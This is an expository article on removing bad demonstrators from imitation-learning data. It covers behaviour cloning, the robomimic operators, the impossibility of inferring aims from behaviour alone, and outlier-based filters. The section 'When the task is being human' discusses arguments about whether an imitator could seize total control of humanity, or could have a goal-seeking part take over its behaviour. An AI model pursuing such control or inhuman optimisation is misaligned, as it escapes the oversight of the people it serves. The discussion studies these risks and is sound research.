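# Filtering bad demonstrators from imitation-learning data when good behaviour has no formal definition

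## Learning from demonstrations and the ways a demonstrator can be bad

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The people or programs recorded are called demonstrators. Each recorded performance is a demonstration, or trajectory, and consists of a sequence of situations with the action the demonstrator took in each. Training turns a set of demonstrations into a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in any situation. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) describes modern large-scale robot control as mainly based on imitation. Language models start out in much the same way, by learning to predict what people write next.

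Textbook accounts usually assume that demonstrators are good at the task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines the field as learning from "proficient agents", which it collectively calls the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the simplest method as relying on a stronger assumption, that the expert acts optimally. Large collections of human behaviour seldom satisfy either assumption.

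### Why imitate at all

The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a designer writes a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. This works well for a board game, where winning and losing are easy to score, but badly for tasks that people know how to do without being able to say what makes them well done. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) recommends imitation for tasks, such as autonomous driving, that experts can easily demonstrate but cannot program.

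A reward function for driving, for example, might give points for progress and deduct them for collisions, harsh braking and speeding. But it would also have to specify how many seconds of delay a metre of extra following distance is worth, and when a driver may cross a solid line to get round a fallen branch. Competent drivers settle such questions daily but could not write down how they weigh one consideration against another. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this point by treating the reward function in imitation learning as something that exists but that the learner never sees. In its example, a driver is scored by an unknown function of car distance, and the recordings do not determine how well any given driving policy would score.

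Imitation avoids the problem by using the drivers' conduct in place of the standard, meaning whatever makes behaviour good in the task at hand, whether or not anyone has written it down. The quality of the learned behaviour then depends on the drivers. Suppose a company records several hundred of them on ordinary roads. Most drive well, but some are jerky on the pedals, some are slow and hesitant, and some habitually speed. A few are aggressive, cutting into gaps and crowding the car in front.

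### What behaviour cloning copies

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given the situation, predict the demonstrated action. For N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, training looks for the policy π that minimises the average negative log-probability of what the demonstrators did:

L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

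A policy that gave probability 1 to every recorded action would have a loss of zero. The loss rises whenever a policy gives a low probability to a demonstrator's action, whether or not the action was good.

Suppose that on an open road with a 50 km/h limit, 70 of 100 recordings show a driver holding 50 km/h and 30 show a driver holding 70. If q(a) is the observed frequency of speed a, the average loss in this situation is −Σ q(a) log π(a). This is the sum of the entropy of q, which the policy cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to π, which measures their mismatch and is zero only when π equals q. The policy with the lowest loss therefore speeds 30% of the time. Its loss, in natural logarithms, is about 0.61. A policy that held 50 km/h with probability 0.95 would have a loss of about 0.93, and training would move it back towards speeding.

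Some versions of behaviour cloning instead minimise the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions. The best single prediction is then the average, here 56 km/h, a speed nobody drove at. Bad demonstrations still affect the result in proportion to their share of the data, but they shift the learned speed all the time instead of causing occasional bursts.

The general rule for a mixed group appears in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020). If the data come from several demonstrators and carry no note of who did what, then even with unlimited data the clone is the weighted mixture

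π(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s)

where πᵢ is the policy of demonstrator i. The weight p(i | s) is the share of the data from situation s that demonstrator i supplied, and this can be far from that person's share of the group. Slow people fill more of the recording. When Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, mixed equal numbers of demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced robot operators, the inexperienced operators' longer demonstrations supplied 66% of the training sequences under the usual sampling scheme. Situations also select for people. At 90 km/h in a 50 zone all the data come from speeders, so a clone that drifts up to that speed has only speeders left to copy.

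### Four kinds of bad demonstration

Whether a large dataset averages out its faults depends on the kind of fault. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023) attributes low-quality data to low-skilled agents, policies unrelated to the task, and noise in the environment. For filtering, it helps to separate four kinds of fault: random slips, low skill, consistent mistakes, and the competent pursuit of a bad aim.

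The jerky driver makes random slips, pressing the pedal a little too hard or too softly regardless of the road. If the policy takes the average or most probable action, more data cancels out the slips and leaves the intended motion. If it samples actions from the learned probabilities, it slips as often as the driver did, and more data only makes the copy more exact. As *Physical AI* points out, low imitation error does not guarantee success on the road, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy encounters. The policy's own small errors will lead it into situations that flawless driving never reaches, so a slip can even be useful if the driver then corrects it.

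Errors can also fail to cancel even when they average zero. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) shifted the recorded joint angles of a two-armed robot by fixed amounts, positive in some batches of demonstrations and negative in others, so that the shifts summed to zero over the dataset. The trained policy succeeded in the delicate part of a test-tube task in 20% of trials, compared with 63% with clean data. These were calibration faults, not operator errors, and each condition had only 30 trials, but the gap is large and the lesson applies to operators too. An error that stays constant through a whole demonstration behaves like a habit, and another demonstrator's opposite habit does not cancel it.

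The hesitant driver's low skill shows up partly as noise, such as wobbling, and partly as a pattern of braking early, waiting too long at junctions and taking corners wide. The same team found that training smooths out much of the roughness of an unskilled performance but keeps most of its inefficiency. They trained four policies to move blocks, replacing 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of 100 clean demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. When the share of poor demonstrations rose from 0% to 80%, the policies kept about 90% of the added path length but only about 45% of the added jerk (abrupt change in acceleration). The extra distance grew roughly with the share of poor data, from about 3 cm at 20% to 12 cm at 50% and 19 cm at 80%. Guo and colleagues found that policies also reproduce slowness. In successful attempts that needed a single grasp, policies trained on inexperienced operators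 took 1.95 times as long from grasp to finish as policies trained on experienced ones, compared with a ratio of 1.74 in the human demonstrations.

Consistent mistakes do not average out. A habitual speeder drives at 60 wherever the limit is 50, perhaps believing that everyone does. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, under regularity conditions on the set of policies considered, the gap between the clone and the demonstrator's own policy shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations therefore bring the clone closer to the demonstrator, faults included. Recording more people instead of more hours helps only if their errors go in different directions, and drivers who misjudge a speed limit mostly overestimate it.

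The aggressive driver steers smoothly, judges gaps to the metre, arrives early and would rank near the top on most measures of skill. But this driver aims to get ahead at other people's expense, and more data make the clone better at doing the same. The speeder wants roughly what a good driver wants and might slow down on being told the limit, while the aggressive driver knows the rules and has other priorities. This difference matters later. Calling any of these people bad already relies on a standard that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

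Collecting more data from the same source does not reliably help, even when nothing is wrong with the demonstrators. In controlled simulations, Park and Levine found cases where a larger dataset produced slightly worse policies than a smaller one drawn from exactly the same distribution. They could not fully explain why.

### The robomimic operators

Most experiments on filtering need demonstrators of known and different ability, and many use demonstrations from the same people. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, released a set of datasets called robomimic, whose multi-human part comes from six teleoperators, people who steer a robot from a distance. They used smartphones to control simulated robot arms while watching a video stream in a web browser. Each recorded 50 demonstrations per task, for a total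 of 300 per task. The researchers labelled two operators Better (experienced), two Okay (adequate) and two Worse (inexperienced). They labelled people rather than individual demonstrations, so even a Worse operator's best attempt counts as Worse. The Transport task needs two arms, so pairs of operators recorded it together, with 50 demonstrations from each of the six possible pairings of the three groups.

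Most of the comparison uses two tasks. In Can, the robot moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. The 2021 study trained policies on the 100 demonstrations from each group and ran each policy 50 times at regular points in training, counting successes within a time limit. The table gives the best success rate from each training run, averaged over three runs.

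| Training data | Average length of a demonstration (steps) | Success, plain behaviour cloning | Success, behaviour cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, Better | 143 | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| Can, Okay | 181 | 72.0% | 95.3% |
| Can, Worse | 304 | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Square, Better | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Square, Okay | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Square, Worse | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

The version with memory uses a recurrent network, which can take earlier moments into account. It nearly eliminates the gap between operators on Can, but much of the gap remains on Square. The groups rank in the same order in every column, and also by demonstration length, which Mandlekar and colleagues treat as a rough proxy for quality.

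Adding poor data to good did not always hurt. On Square, adding the Worse demonstrations to the Better ones lowered plain behaviour cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised the version with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. The mixed set is twice as large, so the comparison confounds quality with quantity, and 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator did better still, at 84.0%. These results are five years old and come from small networks on simulated tasks. In their 2026 re-study of the same operators, Guo and colleagues found that it took about 1.55 Worse demonstrations to match one Better one on Square under the original 25-second limit, though most of that gap closes when the policies get more time.

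All six operators were trying to do the task, so their data mainly represent low skill. A smaller companion dataset comes closer to representing a bad goal. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on Can, placing the can correctly in one and deliberately tossing it out of the robot's workspace in the other. Behaviour cloning with memory is close to perfect on this task when trained on about 100 good demonstrations alone. With the bad demonstrations mixed in, its success rate was 70%, and that of plain behaviour cloning was 64%. These rates are somewhat better than the 50% expected from copying the data exactly, perhaps because the study reports the best result from each run.

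### When the task is being human

The dependence on demonstrators also matters for AI safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a very advanced system trained only to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who had it would accept extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, whereas an advanced imitator is assumed to be a good one. They contrast such imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

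Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six objections, several of which suppose that a goal-seeking part of the imitator could take over its behaviour. One objection, from the researcher David Krueger, is closely related to filtering. He argues that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so a learner might adopt it and pursue X by inhuman means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and most human actions are plainly not optimal. This reply would not apply to a dataset containing only optimal plans, but they doubt anyone could build one, since people cannot in general recognise which plans are optimal.

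The argument depends on who is imitated. "Very few humans" describes a population, and a clone reproduces the few along with the many, in proportion to their share of the data. The weights in the mixture formula also change with the situation. If an imitator ever came close to total power, the relevant demonstrators would be the sort of people who get that far, and they may not resemble the average person. No record exists of how anyone behaves after reaching total power, so the imitator would have to extrapolate. The argument therefore depends heavily on Cohen and Hutter's first premise, that nobody has ever reached it.

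The argument also applies only to pure imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty that keeps them close to a base policy trained purely to predict. In such systems, the demonstrators shape the starting policy and the penalty, but the reward trains the model towards other behaviour.

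## Why a filter needs the standard it was meant to supply

The obvious remedy for bad demonstrators is to remove them before training. For the driving company, that means dropping the speeders and the drivers who cut in, then cloning the rest. But deciding which drivers are bad takes a standard, and the company has none in writing. The difficulty is easiest to examine as an argument with four premises:

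1. A filter ranks demonstrators, or single demonstrations, by some score and drops those at the bottom.
2. The score is right only if it agrees with the standard.
3. Nobody has written the standard down, which is why the company chose imitation.
4. Recorded behaviour does not reveal the standard by itself.

If all four hold, the score must either assume something about the standard or get it from outside the recordings.

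The first premise is close to a definition. Even a filter that only sorts recordings into "keep" and "drop" uses a score with two values, and an engineer who discards recordings by eye is scoring them too. The other premises are open to dispute, especially the fourth, because several hundred drivers and thousands of hours of recordings might seem enough to work out what the drivers are trying to do, and then which of them do it badly.

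### Inferring aims from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's aims from their behaviour. It looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, rather than for good behaviour under a given reward function. Most methods assume that the person acts rationally, or rationally apart from random errors.

Even under that assumption, the recordings don't determine a single reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews a long-known ambiguity. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting the matching amount for leaving it doesn't change the best behaviour, so the altered reward function fits the recordings as well as the original. But the best behaviour under the two functions can differ once the environment changes, for example when a new road opens. An analyst can work out the remaining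 rewards if they know the reward for one action in each situation, how the person discounts the future, and how actions lead to new situations. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the rewards, up to a constant.

The problem gets worse without the assumption of rationality, and a filter for bad demonstrators cannot assume that everyone is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. The first is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The second is a planner p, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) explains an observed policy π if

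p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more recordings could add nothing. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, so every reward function remains possible.

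To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Suppose the company ranks its drivers by how well their policies score under some reward function. If it picks the function that gives 1 to whatever one particular driver does and 0 to anything else, that driver ranks first. Multiplying any reward function by −1 reverses the ranking. By the theorem, each of these functions is compatible with everything that every driver did, provided each driver has a suitable planner, so the company cannot tell from the recordings alone which end of the ranking to cut.

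A cautious compromise cannot guarantee low regret either. Regret is the gap between the score of the best possible policy and the score of the policy used. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. For example, suppose there are two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Always choosing the first action risks a regret of 2, since that action might be worth −1 and the other 1. Tossing a coin to choose reduces the worst-case regret to 1, and no policy can reduce it further.

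### Five accounts of one driver

An example shows what the theorem's planners look like, since the theorem may seem to depend on absurd ones. Suppose a driver meets both wide and narrow gaps in the next lane and always goes rather than waits. An observer who knows the driver well would say that the driver means to take only the wide gaps but misjudges distances, so every gap looks wide. The first row of the table gives that account, and the other rows give four more that fit the same behaviour.

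| Account | Reward at a wide gap (go, wait) | Reward at a narrow gap (go, wait) | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Treats every gap as wide, then takes the higher reward |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Goes, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower immediate reward |
| Sign-reversed | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Treats every gap as wide, then takes the lower reward |

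Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle accounts degenerate, and anyone can build them for any policy. The indifferent planner always outputs the observed policy, so the driver need not want anything. The greedy planner is perfectly rational, and its reward function assigns 1 to whatever the driver does. The anti-greedy planner always picks the worst option, and its reward function penalises whatever the driver does.

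The sign-reversed account can be constructed from the sensible one. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. On this account the driver wants to squeeze into narrow gaps and stay out of wide ones, but reliably does the opposite. A system that inferred this reward function and pursued it competently would cut in at every narrow gap and wait at every wide one.

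The greedy account, though degenerate, fairly describes an aggressive driver, who wants to get into the next lane and does. But it has the same form for every driver and makes each one flawless by their own standards, so a company that applied it to all of them would find nobody to remove.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, does not pick out the sensible account. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

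Any pair that fits the driver yields the driver's policy in one more step, by applying the planner to the reward function. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a short recipe turns the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair the recipe is "ignore the reward and output π". If p_π is that planner and 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere, then

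K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′

for another small constant c′. Together, the two inequalities put the indifferent pair within c + c′ of the simplest pair that exists. The sensible account might be just as simple, but it can win by only a few symbols. The sign-reversed pair differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so the two have about the same complexity, however complicated the sensible account turns out to be.

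Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. An account of a person that others would accept has to include how large each bias is in each situation. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. In one experiment the number came from the last digits of people's social security numbers, and its effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include that difference. The degenerate accounts contain no such detail. The person never errs under the indifferent and greedy accounts, and errs by the same amount at every step under the anti-greedy one.

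This conjecture is weaker than the inequalities. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews of the submitted version (2018). One reviewer called an assumption behind the conjecture strong and unjustified, then accepted the authors' explanation. The same reviewer saw little new in the first theorem, which closely resembles the result of Everitt and colleagues, and considered the argument about simplicity the real contribution. Another reviewer objected that none of the paper's experiments involved people.

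A more direct objection is that the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to describe what the person really wants and how they really go wrong. In that case the shortest program for the policy would contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs, which are built from the policy, would be slightly longer. The inequalities do not exclude this, and the arguments for the conjecture do not refute it outright. Those arguments make a good case that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the policy, and a policy covering everything a person might do is complicated too.

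Even if the objection succeeds, it does little to help a filter. The sensible account would be only a few symbols shorter than the alternatives, and more data could not widen the gap. To use that difference, an engineer would need the shortest program for a person's behaviour, and there is no general method for finding shortest programs.

The same trick does not undermine physics, even though a list of everything that happens fits the evidence as well as the laws of nature do. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No observation will ever separate them, but either will do for prediction. Aims are different because people want to act on them. The sensible and sign-reversed accounts predict exactly the same driving but recommend opposite policies.

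The argument's one acknowledged gap is that program length depends on the programming language. In a specially designed language, the single character "0" could stand for the sensible pair, which would then be the simplest of all. Changing languages alters every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum take little code, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The gap does not rescue the filter, because anyone who designs a language in which the right account of drivers is short has put their own view of drivers into it.

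Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent account in half of all situations and the greedy account in the other half can still meet this requirement.

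### What an assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation of behaviour could establish. Two examples are "people usually choose better options over worse ones" and "a driver who brakes hard and swears did not intend to be there".

A single assumption of this kind can make a large difference. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the problem on simulated demonstrators moving around small grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of demonstrator, some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or gave in to nearby temptations, and each kind also had a version with random noise. The researchers trained a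 neural network to act as the planner while adjusting the rewards, to find a combination that reproduced the demonstrators' moves. They then measured how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

In one version, the researchers first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, which assumes that demonstrators are close to optimal. The inferred rewards then earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6% without that training. But the version without it was better at predicting behaviour. For demonstrators who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new layouts, compared with 63.6% for the other version. A company that chose between the two by how well they fit the recordings would therefore have chosen the version whose rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum.

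The score of 2.6% was also identical for all twelve kinds of demonstrator. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore the rewards and reproduce the observed moves, as the indifferent planner does. If so, ordinary training produces this seemingly contrived account when nothing is added to prevent it.

The results also show how much a wrong assumption about demonstrators can hurt performance. Rewards inferred on the assumption that demonstrators planned flawlessly earned 87.3% of the maximum when the demonstrators did so, but 8.5% when their choices merely contained random noise. The method was more robust when it was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It learned from them how each kind of demonstrator planned, and its inferences on the remaining tasks earned 89.5% on average. These were toy worlds, and most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal, so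 the figures do not show how well the assumption would work with real people.

Knowing exactly how someone errs can be an advantage. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who has to pass a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer. Observers can infer less from weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, the learner's behaviour generally reveals which action it prefers in each situation but not how it ranks the others. The observer can infer much more by assuming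 that the learner is more likely to choose better actions, according to a specific formula.

Inferring what people value from their behaviour works in commercial products when the assumptions are suitable. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google Maps trained on 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It is reasonable to assume that travellers are roughly competent at choosing their own routes, and this assumption supplies what the theorem shows is missing from behaviour alone.

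Filtering out bad demonstrators is harder, because the filter must find the people for whom that assumption fails. Its designer can still assume that most people are competent, or that they err in different ways. Those assumptions may be true, but a recording of what everybody did cannot show that they are.

The theorem also does not cover evidence other than behaviour, but interpreting such evidence still requires assumptions about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. The same action is consistent with opposite aims. If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she was estimating the odds from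 the cards or from Bob's manner, provided that the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. One could also ask her, but her answer helps only on the assumption that she is sincere and knows her own mind, which is often reasonable.

### Recognising good driving without defining it

The third premise, that nobody has written the standard down, is true of many tasks but easy to overstate. People who could not write a reward function for scrambling eggs can still tell when the eggs are overcooked, so they have a standard they can use to judge examples.

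Armstrong and Mindermann link this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find effortless are often the hardest to program. Judging whether someone has made a mistake feels simple, as social skills do, but is very hard to define as an algorithm. This ease of judgment helps with filtering, because a company that cannot write a reward function for driving can still pay an instructor to watch a hundred clips and mark the bad ones. The marks add information that is not in the recordings, as the argument requires, and nobody has to define good driving to get them.

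In everyday cases, different judges would also largely agree. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Observers immediately recognise an over-optimistic plan, even though the behaviour would also fit a desire to lose sleep and be late. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) models how people allow for such mistakes. It separates mistakes about the goal (confusing it with a similar one), mistakes in the plan (locking yourself out because you did not think ahead about the keys) and slips in carrying out the plan. The researchers compared the model's inferences with those of people who watched flawed behaviour and guessed the person's goal.

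Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so this agreement is not a counterexample, even though people constantly infer one another's aims from little more than behaviour. If people reach similar conclusions from evidence that allows any conclusion, they must share assumptions that did not come from the evidence. In another essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes attributing preferences as a stance people take towards one another to find out what somebody wants and help them get it. Armstrong separates this from the stance people take to predict behaviour. If this is right, human judges already have the assumptions a filter lacks, and can supply them by judging individual clips without being able to say what the assumptions are.

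Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that such judges can disagree, which limits how far one can rely on them. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment on a well-known gambling puzzle, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of survey questions can also alter how people describe their own values. This matters little when judging a driver who runs a red light, but it could matter for one who edges forward at a crowded junction, which is considerate in one city and ineffective in another.

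Judges also cannot recognise good behaviour when its consequences are too large or too distant for them to follow. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano expected simple models of human error to suffice for driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He thought goal inference would remain a wide open problem even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, because a more accurate model of the person only leads to a better copy. To do better than the person, a system needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair". Cohen and Hutter's doubt about datasets of only optimal plans rests on the same limit.

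For some tasks the third premise is at least partly false. In the robomimic experiments, a few lines of code can check whether the can is in the right bin, but nobody has written down how smoothly or efficiently the arm should move it there. Researchers often still choose imitation for such tasks because learning by trial and error would be slow or would break the robot. When a written test of success exists, a filter can use it, and the argument applies only to the aspects of quality that the test leaves out.

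### How much of the standard a filter needs

The second premise also needs correcting. A filter that keeps only the best demonstrator needs a score that agrees with the standard at the very top, but one that drops the worst tenth needs agreement only around the cutoff. Its score doesn't have to rank the careful drivers correctly among themselves.

An incomplete and unreliable standard can therefore still be useful. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 recordings from an open road were of speeders, and the clone sped 30% of the time. Suppose a crude test, such as a list of drivers with past speeding fines, removes 20 of the 30 speeders and wrongly removes 10 of the 70 other drivers. That leaves 60 careful recordings and 10 fast ones, so the new clone speeds about 14% of the time, less than half as often as before.

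Most people could list some things a good driver never does, even if they could not define good driving. Such a list can serve as a veto, but it misses any bad behaviour it leaves out. If it covers only collisions, running red lights and speeding, it removes reckless and careless drivers but keeps an aggressive driver who obeys all three rules. That driver then makes up a larger share of the data, because others have been removed. In the example above, the ten wrongly removed drivers might have been the most considerate on the road, and nobody could tell this from the speed figures.

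A score can also agree with the standard by luck. On the robomimic tasks, ranking demonstrations by length alone would have put the three groups of operators in the right order. Researchers can tell that this ranking is correct because they already had labels for the operators. Someone with only the recordings could produce the same ranking but couldn't know it was correct. The premise is best read as a condition for the score to be right. To have grounds for trusting the score, researchers also need to check it against something that reflects the standard.

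### What the recordings leave out

The argument supports the claim that filtering demonstrators requires information about good behaviour that the demonstrations do not contain. This information need not be a formal definition. An instructor reviewing clips can supply it, as can a partial list of forbidden acts or a well-founded belief that most drivers are competent.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this narrower claim by comparing two possible worlds. Suppose a delivery firm and an ambulance service receive the same recordings, in which some drivers push through gaps and others hang back. The delivery firm should drop the drivers who push through, and the ambulance service should keep them. Any procedure that looks only at the recordings behaves identically for both, however many recordings of this kind there are. A fixed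 choice is therefore wrong for one of them. A random choice is wrong at least half the time for one of them, because its chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1.

One sentence from the ambulance service would supply the missing information. The amount needed may be very small, and the proof allows it to come from several sources, including reliable statements of what people want, deliberate experiments, and justified limits on which worlds are possible. The proof rules out getting it without any added evidence or assumption. A filter that appears to need no view of good behaviour usually has one built into its score. Someone who ranks drivers by journey time, for example, has assumed that arriving sooner is better.

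## Outliers and surface signs of quality

Removing outliers is a standard way to clean an unlabelled dataset, and it seems not to require deciding what good behaviour is. An engineer chooses some numbers to describe each demonstration, such as average speed or hardest braking, measures how far each demonstration is from where most of them lie, and drops those beyond a cutoff. For a single number, a common cutoff is three standard deviations from the mean.

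Suppose the driving company records 100 drivers on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. Of these, 95 drive at 120 and 5 keep to the limit. The mean is 119 km/h. The variance is 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 19² = 19, so the standard deviation is about 4.4, and the rule drops anyone below about 106 or above about 132. It removes only the five law-abiding drivers. Filtering therefore reduces the share of the time that a clone keeps to the limit from 5% to zero.

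When drivers fall into two groups, each at a single speed, a group with share p of the data lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean, whatever the two speeds are. This is more than 3 only when p is below 10%, so the rule removes any group smaller than a tenth and keeps any other. If 11 drivers did 200 km/h and 89 did 120, all 11 would stay, because their speeds raise the standard deviation to 25 km/h and leave them only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Measuring distance from the median instead of the mean prevents a small group from escaping removal in this way. But the median on the motorway is 120, so the five careful drivers would still be removed.

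### Good behaviour as the largest consistent group

Removing outliers works when good behaviour is common and bad behaviour is scattered. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, are unusually explicit in assuming that correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and resemble each other more.

Their method, BED, gives each demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains a policy at the same time. Training minimises

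Σᵢ wᵢ · (average squared error of the policy on demonstration i)

while holding the sum of the weights near the number of demonstrations the engineer believes to be good. If the policy cannot predict a demonstration from what it has learned from the others, that demonstration is expensive to keep and its weight falls to 0. Another term penalises demonstrations whose path strays from the weighted average path.

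Sojib and Begum tested BED on real mistakes. They replaced 20% of an expert dataset with poor attempts by fifteen people who had no experience of robotics and steered robot arms by phone. BED missed 4 of 30 failed attempts on the Can task and 7 of 20 on Square. Removing the demonstrations it flagged raised the trained policy's success rate from 59% to 67% on Can and from 23% to 52% on Square. On Can, however, one expert had recorded all the good demonstrations, so BED may partly have detected a change of operator.

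BED did much worse on Can when an expert deliberately threw the can away, missing 13 of 30 such demonstrations. Sojib and Begum attribute this to how much the throws had in common with correct demonstrations, since the expert handled the arm efficiently while pursuing a different goal. The aggressive driver is a similar case. (On the simpler task of lifting a block, BED caught all 20 deliberate failures.)

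### What a majority can guarantee

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) analyses the case where a fraction α of the data is good, meaning drawn from the distribution of interest, and the rest could be anything, including the work of an adversary. If α is above one half, which is the majority assumption, an algorithm can estimate the mean of the good data with an error proportional to that data's spread.

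The guarantee disappears when only half the demonstrators are good. Suppose 50 drivers travel at about 100 km/h and 50 at about 120, and the company knows only that half of them are good. The recordings are the same whichever half that is, as with the delivery firm and the ambulance service, so any single speed the company chooses is at least 10 km/h wrong in one of the two cases.

"Good" in these theorems means only "drawn from the distribution of interest". For the motorway with 95 speeders and five careful drivers, the theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of 120 km/h if the speeders are the group of interest, but it provides no guarantee if the careful drivers are the group of interest.

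When the good data may be a minority, Charikar and colleagues ask for a short list of answers instead of one. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within a chosen error of the truth. Bad data either resembles the good data and shifts the answer slightly, or is very different and forms a separate cluster. The list can be short because only a limited number of clusters can be as large as the good group.

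For example, suppose a company has 1,000 recordings and knows that at least a quarter are good. The recordings form four clusters of 250, at about 80, 100, 120 and 140 km/h. An adversary who controls the other 750 recordings can make only three false clusters of that size, so a list of all four speeds contains the right one.

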